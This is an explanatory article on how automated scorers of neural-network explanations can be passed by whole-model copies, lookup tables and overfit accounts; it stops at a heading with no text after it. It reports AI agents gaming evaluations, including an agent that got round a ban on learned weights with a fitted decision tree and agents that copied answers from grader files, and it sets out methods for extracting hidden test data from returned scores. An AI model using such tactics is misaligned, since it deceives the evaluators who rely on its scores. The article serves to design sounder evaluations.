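# Degenerate explanations of neural networks that pass automated checks: whole-model, lookup-table and overfit accounts

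## What does an automated check of an explanation measure, and what can slip past it?

A degenerate explanation of a neural network is a claim about how the network works that scores highly on an automated test but gives a reader little or no understanding of the network. The problem arises in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies a network's internal numbers to work out how it produces its outputs. Researchers in this field increasingly let programs grade explanations, partly because AI systems can now write more of them than people have time to read. A program can most easily check whether predictions drawn from an explanation match what the network does. An explanation can easily pass this check by restating the whole network, storing the right answers, or containing enough adjustable parts to match almost anything.

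### Weights, activations and mechanisms

A neural network is a long calculation made of multiplications, additions and a few simple non-linear functions. Its weights are numbers that training adjusts a little at a time until the outputs come out right, and they then stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes from a particular input, so they change with the input. Anyone who has the network's file can read all of these numbers. But a Stanford AI Lab post on causal explanation points out that walking through the arithmetic does not answer the questions people have, such as whether a model is safe to deploy.

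Most current language models are transformers. A transformer reads its input as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or, in a toy case, numbers) and keeps a list of activations for each position. Its components read from these lists and add their results to them. An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes how much to attend to that position and each earlier one, then brings in a weighted average of information from them. The other main component, the multi-layer perceptron, transforms the list at each position separately.

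*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses "mechanism" to mean the way activations and the operations on them combine to produce a particular behaviour. A circuit is one way of describing a mechanism. It specifies some of the network's components and the connections that carry information between them. A mechanistic explanation is therefore a claim about which parts do what, and in what order, when the network shows the behaviour.

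### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to output the largest of four input tokens, each a whole number from 0 to 63. They wanted to prove guarantees about the network's accuracy, but it is also useful for studying explanations because it is tiny and they worked out much of how it operates.

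The network has one layer with one attention head, no multi-layer perceptron and no bias terms. It has 8,320 weights: 2,048 for token embeddings (32 for each of the 64 possible tokens), 128 for position embeddings (32 for each of the four positions), 4,096 in the attention head's four 32-by-32 matrices, and 2,048 in a final matrix that turns the result into a score for each possible answer. There are 64<sup>4</sup> = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to run the network on every one. The researchers found this infeasible for inputs longer than four tokens. They trained the network 151 times from different random starting points and got a mean accuracy of 0.9992, with a standard deviation of 0.0015, so the trained networks get about 13,400 inputs wrong on average.

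The attention head first gives each token a score that rises steadily with the token's value and hardly depends on anything else. The score rises by 1.236 on average for each step up in value, and since attention is proportional to the exponential of the score, a token gets about 3.4 times the attention of a token one step lower. Given 3, 17, 41 and 40, the head should put roughly 77 percent of its attention on 41, nearly all of the rest on 40, and next to nothing on the other two. The head then raises each token's output score in proportion to the attention that token received, so the largest token gets the largest increase and the model outputs it.

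"Attend to the largest token and copy it" is a fair but simplified summary of this. With the same average slope, a 63 among three 62s gets only a little over half of the attention. The copying is also unreliable for tokens below about 7, but this matters little because only 2,401 of the possible inputs consist entirely of tokens that small.

Part of the evidence for the summary comes from an intervention, in which researchers change a network's internal values during a run to see what happens. Gross and colleagues zeroed the part of the attention score that depends on a token's position. Mean accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993, so token order plays no real part in how these networks find the largest token.

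### The scoring loop

An automated scorer replaces the human reader of such a summary with a procedure. Somebody, a person or an AI agent, submits an explanation in a form that a program can test. The scorer then draws tests that the submitter has not seen, which may be fresh inputs or interventions. For each test it derives a prediction from the explanation, runs the real network, and compares the two. At the end it returns one number. When the comparison is a plain match or mismatch, that number is

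fidelity = (tests on which the prediction equals the network's result) ÷ (all tests).

Other versions of the loop differ mainly in the comparison. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reproduces one for plain-language labels of internal features. These labels are simpler than accounts of a mechanism. A language model reads the label and predicts, on a scale from 0 to 10, how strongly the feature will respond to various pieces of text. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the actual activations.

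In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent notices something odd in a model's responses, such as a coding mistake, and runs 5 to 15 experiments to find its cause. In each experiment, it changes the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. The researchers use these measurements to score predictions about whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The agent also writes an explanation of the behaviour, but the researchers don't use it for scoring. They describe the explanations as often compelling but expect many to be partly wrong or to omit important details.

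The Stanford AI Lab post gives a small example of a test by intervention. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone claims that it first adds the first two and stores their sum in a particular hidden unit. The claimed partial sum is 4 for the input 1, 3, 5 and 9 for the input 4, 5, 6. The tester runs the network on both inputs, then runs it again on the first while overwriting the hidden unit with its value from the second. If the claim is right, the network should now output 9 + 5 = 14 instead of the original 9. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted output.

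### Fidelity and mechanistic faithfulness

The swap test exists because a correct output is weak evidence of how the network reached it. Fidelity is how closely an explanation's predictions match the network's behaviour on the tests used. An explanation is mechanistically faithful if it describes the computation that the network actually performs. An explanation can have high fidelity without being mechanistically faithful.

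One way to find the largest of four numbers is to compare the first two, compare the last two, and then compare the winners. As an account of the largest-of-four network, this knockout tournament gives the same output as "attend to the largest and copy it" on all 16,777,216 inputs. The two accounts are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they have the same outputs on every input considered, so no test of outputs alone can distinguish them, however many inputs it uses and however well those inputs are hidden. But the tournament is a false account of the network, which weighs all four tokens in a single attention step and doesn't use the winner of any earlier round to produce its answer.

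The Stanford AI Lab post reports that a network can do its task perfectly and still fail the swap tests for the algorithm that researchers had in mind. Barez and colleagues state the general point more cautiously, saying that good results on a finite set of behavioural tests do not guarantee any particular mechanism.

Some evidence also suggests that AI agents can earn a respectable prediction score without seeing the target model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues gave some predicting agents tools for reading the model's activations and gave others only the conversation transcript. The agents with tools did no better. The behaviours tested were mostly simple, so the result does not show that internal evidence is useless in general. But a good prediction score alone does not show whether the predictor knew anything about the mechanism.

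### Four accounts of one network

Suppose we give four explanations of the largest-of-four network to a scorer that measures only agreement. The first is the rule "attend to the largest token and copy it". A person can hold this rule in mind, check it against the attention scores, and use it to guess where the network might go wrong, for instance among very small tokens.

The second is a whole-model account, which names, copies or calls the entire network, as in "the output is whatever these 8,320 weights compute." It is true and mechanistically faithful, since it describes exactly the computation the network performs. But it doesn't reduce that computation to anything a reader could follow, and a test of faithfulness alone would not catch this.

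The third account, a lookup table, stores inputs with their outputs and states no rule. A complete table is possible for this network, with one entry for every input, or about two thousand times as many entries as the network has weights. The table doesn't describe attention or copying, and it would "explain" equally well a second network that produced the same outputs in a completely different way.

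The fourth is an overfit account. The submitter takes a flexible function, such as a long polynomial or another neural network, and adjusts its parameters until its outputs match the target network's. The match comes from this adjustment, so if the target had behaved differently, the same procedure would have matched it about as well with different parameter values. An overfit account may still look more like an explanation than a lookup table does, because it has a structure and its parts may have names.

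| Account | What the submitter hands in | Agreement over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | one sentence | 0.9992 on average |
| Whole-model | 8,320 weights | 1 |
| Complete lookup table | 16,777,216 answers | 1 |
| Fitted function | as many parameters as the submitter likes | as close to 1 as the parameters allow |

The rule has the lowest guaranteed score of the first three. It always predicts the true maximum, so it loses a mark whenever the network is wrong. The copy and the table reproduce the network's mistakes, and a fitted function with enough parameters can learn most of them. The difference may not show on a small test. With a thousand randomly chosen inputs, the rule would get a perfect score and tie with the others a little under half the time. It can never score higher than the copy. Fidelity cannot exceed 1, and a copy of the network has a fidelity of 1 on any test because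 the scorer is comparing the network with itself.

Interventions would expose the tournament, which predicts the wrong result when somebody tampers with one of its supposed early rounds. They would not expose the whole-model account, because a copy responds to every intervention just as the original does. A table can hold entries for interventions as well as inputs, and a submitter can fit parameters to either. The difficulty is that the check scores only agreement. Better tests of agreement can push the rule further down the ranking, but they cannot lift it to the top.

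### When agents write the explanations

Degenerate explanations that pass automated checks would not matter much if explanations came only from researchers who wrote a few a year for colleagues to read, because both the writer and the reviewer would recognize a table of sixteen million answers as degenerate.

AI agents change the quantities involved. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system that generates hypotheses about the mechanisms inside models, runs the experiments and verifies the results, then feeds what it has found into the next round. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, had an agent describe the role of each component in six known circuits. It made 6,382 calls to its experimental tools along the way, about 14 for each component analysis. They argue that evaluation has to keep pace with output on this scale, and their own attempt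 shows how much an automated comparison can miss. They graded the agent's final descriptions against those in published papers. A simpler system, which received a fixed batch of results and could run no experiments of its own, scored about as well, because the comparison gave no credit for how either had reached its conclusions. (The underlying language model could also recite one of the published circuits from memory.)

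Coding agents also optimise for the score they are given. The clearest example comes from a neighbouring problem, learning readable classifiers from data, where no network needs explaining. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) asked coding agents for short lists of if/then rules and ruled out stored training examples and learned weights in the submitted program. The researchers expected the agents to study the examples and think of rules. In 10 of its 24 runs, one agent, Sol, downloaded standard machine-learning software instead, and in one of those runs it fitted a decision tree and copied the branches out as if/then statements. The result met every stated requirement, and nothing in the finished rules showed where they had come from. When the researchers repeated the runs and forbade this approach, Sol's error rate on their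 seven main datasets rose from 20.7 to 22.9 percent.

*Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly revise interpretable models to pass automated tests. Of the 200 tests, 157 were set aside to check whether a model's written form merely contained the answers to the other 43.

Any of this can happen without an agent intending to cheat, if it tries many candidate explanations and keeps the one that scores highest. For the largest-of-four network, the rule scores 0.9992 and the copy scores 1, so such an agent will discard the rule.

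## Why does restating the whole network earn full marks?

On a test of agreement, a copy of the largest-of-four network always scores at least as high as the rule "attend to the largest token and copy it". A whole-model account also gets a perfect score on causal scrubbing, even though that test intervenes on the network's internals and requires the submitter to make claims about particular parts. This is possible because the explanation determines which interventions the scorer may make, and a submitter can write an explanation that allows only interventions that have no effect.

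### How causal scrubbing tests an explanation

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* appeared in 2022. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, wanted something like the automatic tests that programmers run on software, so that checking an explanation would depend less on a researcher's judgement. The method starts from a behaviour that can be measured as an average over a dataset. Usually this is the network's loss, a number that grows as its answers get worse. The submitter then supplies three things:

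- a graph of the network, in which each node is a step in the calculation and each edge carries a value from one step to the next. The submitter may rearrange the calculation, for instance by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as the result stays the same on every input in the dataset;
- a simpler graph, the interpretation, whose nodes compute things that a person can name;
- a mapping that pairs each node of the interpretation with a different node of the network and preserves the connections between them.

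The mapping specifies where the network stores a piece of information but not how the activations encode it. The submitter declares a network node unimportant by leaving it out of the mapping.

Redwood's worked example is a network that reads three numbers. According to the explanation, node A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, node B does the same for the second, and node D combines their results to compute whether at least one of the two numbers is greater than 3. The third number and node C don't matter. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both have a first number greater than 3, so A should carry the same information in both runs. A tester can run the network on (5, 6, 7), give A its activation from (8, 0, 4), and expect no loss of performance. The tester can also give C its activation from any input.

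Other tests of importance set an activation to zero or to its average. Redwood's researchers prefer to replace it with the activation from another input. This keeps the kind of value the network normally receives and removes only its connection to the current input.

Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as it can in a single run:

1. Draw a reference input at random and start at the network's output.
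2. Look at each node that feeds the current one. If the interpretation says that it matters, draw a new input at random from those that give its partner the same value as the reference input does. Work out the node's activation by repeating these steps further back, with the new input as the reference.
3. If the interpretation says that the node doesn't matter, take its activation from a random input. All the unimportant nodes that feed the current one share the same random input.
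4. Compute the current node from this mixture of activations.

After many runs, the scorer averages the loss and puts it on a scale. A companion post, the *Causal scrubbing* appendix, gives the formula:

loss recovered = (scrubbed loss − shuffled loss) ÷ (normal loss − shuffled loss) × 100 percent.

The shuffled loss is the loss measured after randomly re-pairing the network's outputs with the correct answers. An explanation recovers 100 percent of the loss if the replacements don't increase it, and 0 percent if they raise it to the shuffled loss.

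Redwood tried this on induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text, they make B more likely when A appears again. A simple account of these heads in a two-layer language model recovered only 35 percent. The researchers then revised the account to let information through more pathways, for example by allowing the head to compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, and it recovered 86 percent. These revisions may well be correct, but letting more information through also leaves the scorer fewer replacements to make, which can raise the score even if no one has learned anything about the network.

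### If everything matters, nothing changes

Redwood Research describes an explanation as an "intervention blacklist": the submitter rules out certain replacements, and the scorer makes all the others. The method doesn't limit how many replacements a submitter can rule out.

Suppose someone submits the largest-of-four network as its own interpretation, with every node paired with itself. The scorer draws 3, 17, 41, 40 as the reference input and starts at the output. It can replace the activation of each node that feeds the output only with one from an input that produces exactly the same activation there, so the replacement changes nothing. The same is true at every earlier step, back to the tokens. The scrubbed network therefore computes what the ordinary network computes, the scrubbed loss equals the normal loss, and the formula divides a number by itself. The account recovers 100 percent,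 as it would for any network that performs differently from shuffled answers.

The submitter doesn't even need to copy the network to earn full marks. Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, consider an interpretation in which every node only passes the input along. Every node then contains all the information about the input, so the scorer can't replace anything, and causal scrubbing always accepts the account. The swap test described in the Stanford AI Lab post does better because it also runs the interpretation and compares its output with the network's. But it would still accept a literal copy, which predicts the result of every swap. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes in a footnote that, without a requirement of simplicity, the network counts as a causal model of itself.

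Someone who knows nothing about how a network works could therefore get opposite scores, depending on which claim they submit. If they claimed that its outputs have nothing to do with its inputs, the scorer would replace everything and the account would recover 0 percent. Claiming that everything matters would instead recover 100 percent. A commenter on the Redwood post calls this second claim the null hypothesis, the state of knowing nothing about a model.

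### Sufficiency without necessity

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem while looking for a way for AI developers to prove they understand their models. He objected that causal scrubbing establishes that an explanation is sufficient for the behaviour but not that it is necessary, so he expected it to allow the trivial explanation that the entire model is relevant to every behaviour.

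*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) defines a circuit as necessary if removing it from the network removes the behaviour, and as sufficient if it produces the behaviour when added to some minimal part of the network, or to nothing. By these definitions the whole network is both, because it produces the behaviour and removing it removes the behaviour. To exclude the whole network, a test has to check whether the behaviour depends on each part of the explanation, a property that researchers usually call minimality.

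*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines several strengths of minimality. A circuit is quasi-minimal if it contains at least one element it needs in order to work. This excludes very little. The whole largest-of-four network qualifies, because it would fail without its final matrix. Local minimality requires that removing any single element breaks the circuit. The whole network doesn't meet this requirement, since Gross and colleagues could zero the position-dependent part of its attention score without harming its accuracy. But even a locally minimal circuit can be much larger than necessary. In one small example, removing any one of a circuit's three nodes breaks it, but removing two together does not, because the remaining node is enough by itself. Ruling out such circuits takes a stronger requirement. The strongest, cardinal minimality, requires that no smaller circuit works.

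*MechRL* (2026) describes reinforcement-learning agents that search for circuits. Its researchers worry that a high-scoring circuit may be an artefact of the reward, so they check whether it contains the components that people had already found, whether removing it destroys the behaviour, and whether a random circuit of the same size fails to reproduce the behaviour. The whole network would pass the first two checks, because it contains every component and removing it destroys any behaviour. It would fail the third, because the only circuit of its size is the network itself, which reproduces the behaviour.

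Honest explanations have this problem in a milder form. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* re-examined circuits from earlier papers and found two that approximated the model almost as well after 20 percent of their edges were removed. The researchers who first described these circuits weren't trying to fool a scorer, but nothing had forced them to remove the unneeded edges.

### A charge and an adversary

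Redwood replied to Hubinger with a description of experiments that partly addressed his point. The researchers were using gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks, to search for causal scrubbing explanations, and had added two conditions.

One condition penalised explanations for size. The penalty grew with the number of dimensions an explanation listed as used for a behaviour in the residual stream (the list of activations that a transformer keeps for each position). In the largest-of-four network, the stream has 32 dimensions at each position, and a whole-model account includes all of them, so it receives the maximum penalty. This gives the submitter a reason to call something unimportant, and the scorer can replace anything the submitter calls unimportant.

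The other condition was that an explanation had to withstand an adversary. The adversary may add back parts of the model that the submitter left out, and the explanation fails if this changes the scrubbed model's predictions by much. This condition catches omissions that causal scrubbing alone might miss or even reward. Redwood Research gives the example of a circuit for working out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something, in which some attention heads make the right answer less likely. These heads may be useful elsewhere, by weakening a rule of thumb where it doesn't apply, but on sentences where it does apply they only make predictions worse. An account that leaves them out therefore overestimates how much the rule of thumb contributes. An adversary can put the heads back and show that the prediction changes.

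A check needs both an adversary and a penalty for including more of the network. An adversary alone can't undermine an explanation that restates the whole network, because there is nothing left to add. A penalty alone rewards leaving things out, and the average loss doesn't always show what is missing.

The researchers didn't claim that their reply settled every concern, and some remain. A submitter could claim only a few dimensions but give an incomprehensible account of what the network does with them. It's also not always clear what the adversary should do, because the researchers had no general method for combining two explanations that rearrange the network's calculation in incompatible ways. The scorer must also decide how heavily to penalize size, unless they report fidelity at a range of sizes.

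### When one node stands for the whole computation

The *Causal scrubbing* appendix allows a submitter to merge several nodes of the network into one, and to write an interpretation at almost any level of detail. Someone can therefore merge the entire network into a single node and give it a sensible name, so that the result doesn't look like a whole-model account.

Suppose an interpretation of the largest-of-four network has only one node between the input and the comparison with the correct answer. The node is called "the largest token" and corresponds to the whole network. For the input 3, 17, 41, 40, the scorer can substitute any other input whose largest token is 41, such as 41, 5, 0, 12. It runs the network on the substitute and compares the output with 41, the correct answer for both inputs. Over many runs, each input comes up as often as it would without substitution, and the scorer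 always compares the network's output with the correct answer for the input it ran on. The average loss can't change, so the interpretation recovers 100 percent of the loss.

This calculation doesn't depend on what the network does. A network that always output the *smallest* token would have a very high loss, but scrubbing would leave that loss unchanged too, so the explanation "it finds the largest token" would again recover 100 percent.

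Even when the name correctly describes the network's outputs, it doesn't specify the mechanism. The knockout tournament and "attend to the largest and copy it" become the same account once a submitter merges each into one node. Scrubbing can distinguish them only if the submitter splits the node into separate steps. A more detailed tournament account would have to specify which part of the network holds the winner of the first two tokens, and replacements there would damage the output.

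*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested this on small artificial graphs instead of trained networks, so that the true mechanism was known. One graph took two digits from 1 to 9 and computed whether 1 divided by the first was less than 1 divided by the second. The explanation being tested was a single node that computed whether the first digit was greater than the second, which always gives the same answer but omits the divisions. After 10,000 resamplings its loss was 0, the same as for the correct explanation, while random labels gave a loss of 0.49.

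The two calculations give the same results only on the inputs in the test. They disagree for 2 and −1, because 2 is greater than −1 but 1/2 is not less than 1/(−1). The researchers conclude that an explanation is only as reassuring as the most malicious mechanism compatible with it. They recommend more specific explanations and would like a scorer to measure specificity as well as fidelity.

The score often falls as an explanation becomes more specific. Redwood tested claims about a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The basic claim was that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses match and that the string starts with an opening one, and the third checks that the nesting never goes below zero. When details were added about where the first two heads get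 their information, the explanation scored 88 percent. Adding details about the third head instead gave 84 percent, and including both sets of details gave 72 percent. The most detailed explanation scored lowest because each extra detail gave the scorer more replacements to make. The researchers say they prefer specific explanations, other things being equal, but the scoring formula doesn't reward specificity.

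### False explanations that break even on average

Whole-model and one-node accounts pass because they rule out the replacements that would test them. Causal scrubbing can also give a perfect score after making replacements that do real damage.

Causal scrubbing often works well. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* begins with a successful test on an artificial graph that added four digits from left to right. The researchers wrote 24 explanations, one for each possible order of the digits, and scrubbed each one. The correct order had a loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for random labels. Swapping the first two digits made no difference, because the graph adds those two together first either way. Other changes of order raised the loss, and it rose further the more additions an explanation got wrong. All 24 explanations predict the same total, so a test of outputs alone would have given them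 all full marks.

The failures involve graphs that do their task badly. In one, the correct answer is 1 when two input bits differ, but the graph always returns the first bit, so it is right half the time. The false explanation is that it returns the second bit. Scrubbing therefore keeps the second bit fixed and draws the first at random, which corrects as many answers as it spoils. The researchers measured a loss of 0.50 before scrubbing and 0.51 after, and count this as full recovery. Strictly, the recovery percentage is undefined here, because random labels also give a loss of 0.50 and the formula would divide by zero.

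Their other example doesn't have this flaw. The graph adds up a list of numbers and then wrongly adds 2, so it is always off by exactly 2. The last number in each list is either 1 or −1, and the false explanation says that this number doesn't matter. Scrubbing replaces it with the last number from a random list:

| What the replacement does | Share of cases | Error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the last number the same | 50 percent | 2 |
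| Turns 1 into −1 | 25 percent | 0 |
| Turns −1 into 1 | 25 percent | 4 |

The average error is still 2, compared with 6 for random labels, so the explanation recovers 100 percent even though half of the individual answers have changed.

Looking at each answer separately would expose both explanations, and the researchers recommend doing so. They also warn against relying on causal scrubbing when a model makes many errors, because a false explanation can then more easily make up on some inputs for what it loses on others. They report that people at Redwood had also begun to look at individual losses. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix says Redwood had preferred the average because some of what a network does is noise, and comparing every output would require explanations to account for that noise too.

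Comparing individual answers does not rule out a whole-model account, because that account reproduces every answer, including the noise. The one-node account of the two digits also passes this check, because it never changes an answer.

### What Redwood claims for the method

This is consistent with Redwood's own description. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix says that many rearrangements of a network's calculation are trivial or unenlightening. For instance, a submitter can always replace the calculation with a lookup table, or with the constant zero if the model performs perfectly, because its loss is then always zero. The appendix says that causal scrubbing is meant to check whether a given interpretation is faithful, not to ensure that people submit only mechanistic ones. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer write-up of the same work by Chan,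 Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, adds that passing doesn't guarantee that an explanation is desirable.

This division of labour is reasonable when a researcher proposes an explanation and wants to know whether it holds up, because the researcher has already excluded the trivial accounts by not proposing them. But Redwood also hoped to use the method for automated searches and to train AI models to write highly rated explanations. Redwood did say that people would need to understand the results, but that requirement is not part of the score. A search based only on the loss recovered would not favour the 72 percent account of the parenthesis checker over the claim that everything matters.

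Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote that few people had built on it, partly because it made their explanations look bad. He thought the explanations deserved their low scores. Even so, a researcher who reports 72 percent looks worse than one who reports 100 percent, and readers can't tell from the scores which of them has explained anything.

### Programs that call the network

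If the explanation is a program, a whole-model account can be a single line that passes the input to the network and returns the output. It is short and, like any copy, matches the network on every input and intervention.

Forbidding such calls doesn't solve the problem, because a submitter can paste the 8,320 weights of the largest-of-four network into the program as plain numbers and write out the multiplications, which takes only a few more lines. They can also train a second network to imitate the first and include that instead. Neither program calls the original network, and neither explains any more than the original line did. An agent got round Kumar, Cohen and Cohen's ban on learned weights in a similar way, by using a fitted decision tree.

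A ban also excludes some useful explanations. Researchers at Redwood Research often want to test a partial account of a component, such as a formula *f* that roughly predicts the output of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). They rewrite the component as

MLP(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + (MLP(*x*) − *f*(*x*)),

and claim that the first term matters and the bracketed remainder doesn't. The two sides are equal by definition, so the rewrite is always legitimate, and scrubbing can then test the claim by replacing the remainder with its value from another input. But the remainder contains a call to the network. A scorer that rejected every call would reject this account along with the one-line copy.

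A scoring penalty can separate programs that restate the whole network from programs that explain most of it. Suppose a scorer penalizes a program for each network weight it uses to produce its prediction, whether the program calls the network for that weight or contains it as a number. Calling the whole largest-of-four network then adds a penalty of 8,320 units, and so does pasting it in. The scorer penalizes an imitation for the imitation's own weights. If a program explains most of the network and calls one small part, the penalty covers only that part. The scorer still has to stop programs from fetching a copy from somewhere it can't inspect. It also needs a defensible penalty for referring to the network, which is harder to set when the penalty is measured in bits.

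For the largest-of-four network, the copy scores only 0.0008 higher than the rule on average, so a penalty of one ten-millionth of a point per weight would put the rule ahead, if we ignore the small penalty on the rule itself. The penalty would have to be much larger for the parenthesis checker. The most detailed account of it recovered 72 percent, so the total penalty on a copy would have to exceed 28 percentage points before that account could score higher.

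## How does a table of stored answers pass, and do hidden tests stop it?

A penalty on network weights does not affect a lookup-table account, because a table uses no weights. A table is also the easiest degenerate explanation to produce. The submitter runs the network on the inputs that the scorer will use and submits a list of the outputs. The table gets a full score if the submitter knows or can guess the test inputs, or if there are few enough possible inputs to list them all.

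### A table of a thousand answers

Suppose a scorer tests explanations of the largest-of-four network on a public list of 1,000 inputs. A submitter builds a table that stores the network's output for each listed input and gives a default answer for any other. The table scores 100 percent, so the rule "attend to the largest token and copy it" can at best match that score.

Now suppose the scorer draws 1,000 fresh inputs at random instead. The chance that any one of them is in the table is about 1 in 16,800, so the table almost always has to give its default answer. The best default is 63, because the largest of four random tokens is 63 more often than it is any other number. A single token differs from 63 with probability 63/64, so at least one of the four is 63 with probability

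1 − (63/64)<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.061.

The table's score falls from 100 percent to about 6.1 percent. Adding entries raises the score slowly. To match the network on half of all inputs, the table would need about 7.4 million entries, even if it stored only inputs that the default gets wrong.

A submitter can shrink the table by learning something about the network. If they notice that token order hardly matters, they can store one entry for each unordered combination of four tokens, which takes 766,480 entries. If they notice that only the largest token matters, they need only 64 entries, and the table is then equivalent to the rule.

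Tests of language models are often much smaller than this. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues gave their agent 20 prompts for each circuit, and a table can easily store 20 answers. Researchers also tend to generate such prompts from a template with a short list of names and objects, which makes new ones easy to guess. Even randomly drawn inputs are predictable if the submitter knows the seed, the number used to start the random number generator.

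How well a table scores on unseen inputs depends on the task. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following hidden rules about ten listed facts. An agent saw a model's answers to 10 inputs and had to predict its answers to 90 others. The rules said yes to between 40 and 60 percent of inputs, so a table that stored the ten answers and gave the same default answer to everything else would be right about half the time. A score of 55 percent would therefore mean very little here, but it would be far above what a small table could reach on the largest-of-four network.

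Zhong and colleagues included a better kind of table among their baselines. For a new input, it gives the answer of the most similar stored input. A scorer that reports what such a baseline earns makes it easier to see how much an explanation adds. (More flexible ways of filling the gaps between stored answers can do well on unseen data, which makes them overfit accounts rather than tables.)

### What keeps a test hidden

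The simplest protection is to draw new inputs after the submitter has handed in the explanation, using a random seed they can't find out. This is easier for a scorer of explanations than for most examiners, because it can get the correct answer for each new input by running the network once.

Fresh inputs from the usual distribution can still miss the cases that matter. The largest-of-four network copies some small tokens unreliably, and 2,401 inputs are made up entirely of those tokens. About 87 percent of random thousand-input tests would contain none of these inputs. Uniform sampling also favours the default answer of 63. If the scorer first picked the largest token evenly from 0 to 63 and then filled in the other three, the default would be correct on only 1.6 percent of inputs.

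Haklay and colleagues found that a published description of an attention head looked much weaker on a wider range of text. Earlier researchers had studied the head, in a small language model called Pythia-160M, on a single kind of sentence. They labelled it a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. On 150 examples from a large general collection of text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. The label may still be right for the original sentences. A fair scorer would ask submitters to say which inputs an explanation covers, then test it across all of them, including kinds that weren't in the visible examples.

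Interventions need to be hidden too. A swap test on the largest-of-four network can use any of about 2.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> ordered pairs of inputs at each place where the scorer could make a swap, which is far too many to store. But if the scorer uses a public list of a few hundred swaps, the submitter can run them all beforehand and add the results to the table.

The interventions must also change the network's output. If the scorer zeroed the position-dependent part of the largest-of-four network's attention score, a complete table of the network's ordinary answers would still predict the result at least 99.8 percent of the time, without taking the intervention into account. Scorers can guard against this by choosing interventions that often change the output and by reporting the score of an account that always predicts no change.

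None of these precautions help if the submitter can read the scorer's files. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave AI agents multi-step computing tasks and logged which files they opened. One agent that was supposed to search a long log for certain records instead copied precomputed answers from a file meant for the grader. Across 13 models, the share of runs with such exploits ranged from none to roughly one in seven. Closing the openings removed most of the exploits without making the agents less successful at the tasks.

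All of those models predate 2026, so the rates may not apply to current agents. Thaman also found that some models that almost never exploited the grader on standard tasks did so more often on harder ones. This finding may matter more for interpretability, because explaining a network honestly is often much harder than finding a shortcut.

Thaman graded the results outside the agents' workspace, on data the agents couldn't see. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a similar separation for a benchmark they haven't yet run. The agent would work in one sealed software environment, and the scorer would run in another that the agent can't change. Neither would have internet access, so the agent couldn't look up solutions. When the explanation is a program, the scorer also has to block that program from reading the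 test files, or it could fetch the answers during the test.

### How returned scores reveal a fixed test

Submitters can learn about secret test inputs from their scores if the scorer uses the same inputs every time. Someone who has never run the largest-of-four network could do this with a fixed hidden set of 1,000 inputs. They first submit a program that always outputs 63, and learn from the score how many hidden inputs have that answer. They then submit a program that outputs 63 for half of all possible inputs and something invalid for the rest, and learn how many of those hidden inputs are in the chosen half.

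There are 2<sup>24</sup> possible inputs, so halving the region 24 times identifies one hidden input. Finding all 1,000, along with their answers, takes at most about 24,000 submissions. A table of these 1,000 entries then scores 100 percent. Few people would have the patience for this, but an AI agent could do it with a short script.

Information about held-out data can leak into a model without anyone intending it. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains that a held-out test gives a fair estimate only if the model doesn't depend on the held-out data. Once somebody changes the model because of its score on that data, the model depends on the data.

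Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how much reusing held-out data can inflate a score. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50 percent. A simulated analyst found numbers that correlated with the labels in the training data, kept those with the same correlation in the held-out data, and combined the best 500 into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63 percent on the held-out data. The analyst's procedure was a common one, but it used the held-out data both to choose the numbers and to grade the result.

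A deliberate attack can do the same with nothing but returned scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe one for machine-learning competitions in which each answer is 0 or 1:

1. Submit *k* random lists of answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50 percent.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With *k* submissions and *n* hidden answers, the false gain grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), so four times as many submissions roughly double it. Blum and Hardt simulated a competition with 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The attack raised the public score well above 50 percent, but accuracy on the other 8,000 answers stayed at chance.

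In those competitions, contestants can see the inputs and only the answers are secret. Hiding the inputs as well wouldn't stop the attack, because the submitter could send programs that give an arbitrary answer to every possible input and then combine the programs that scored well.

### Giving less away

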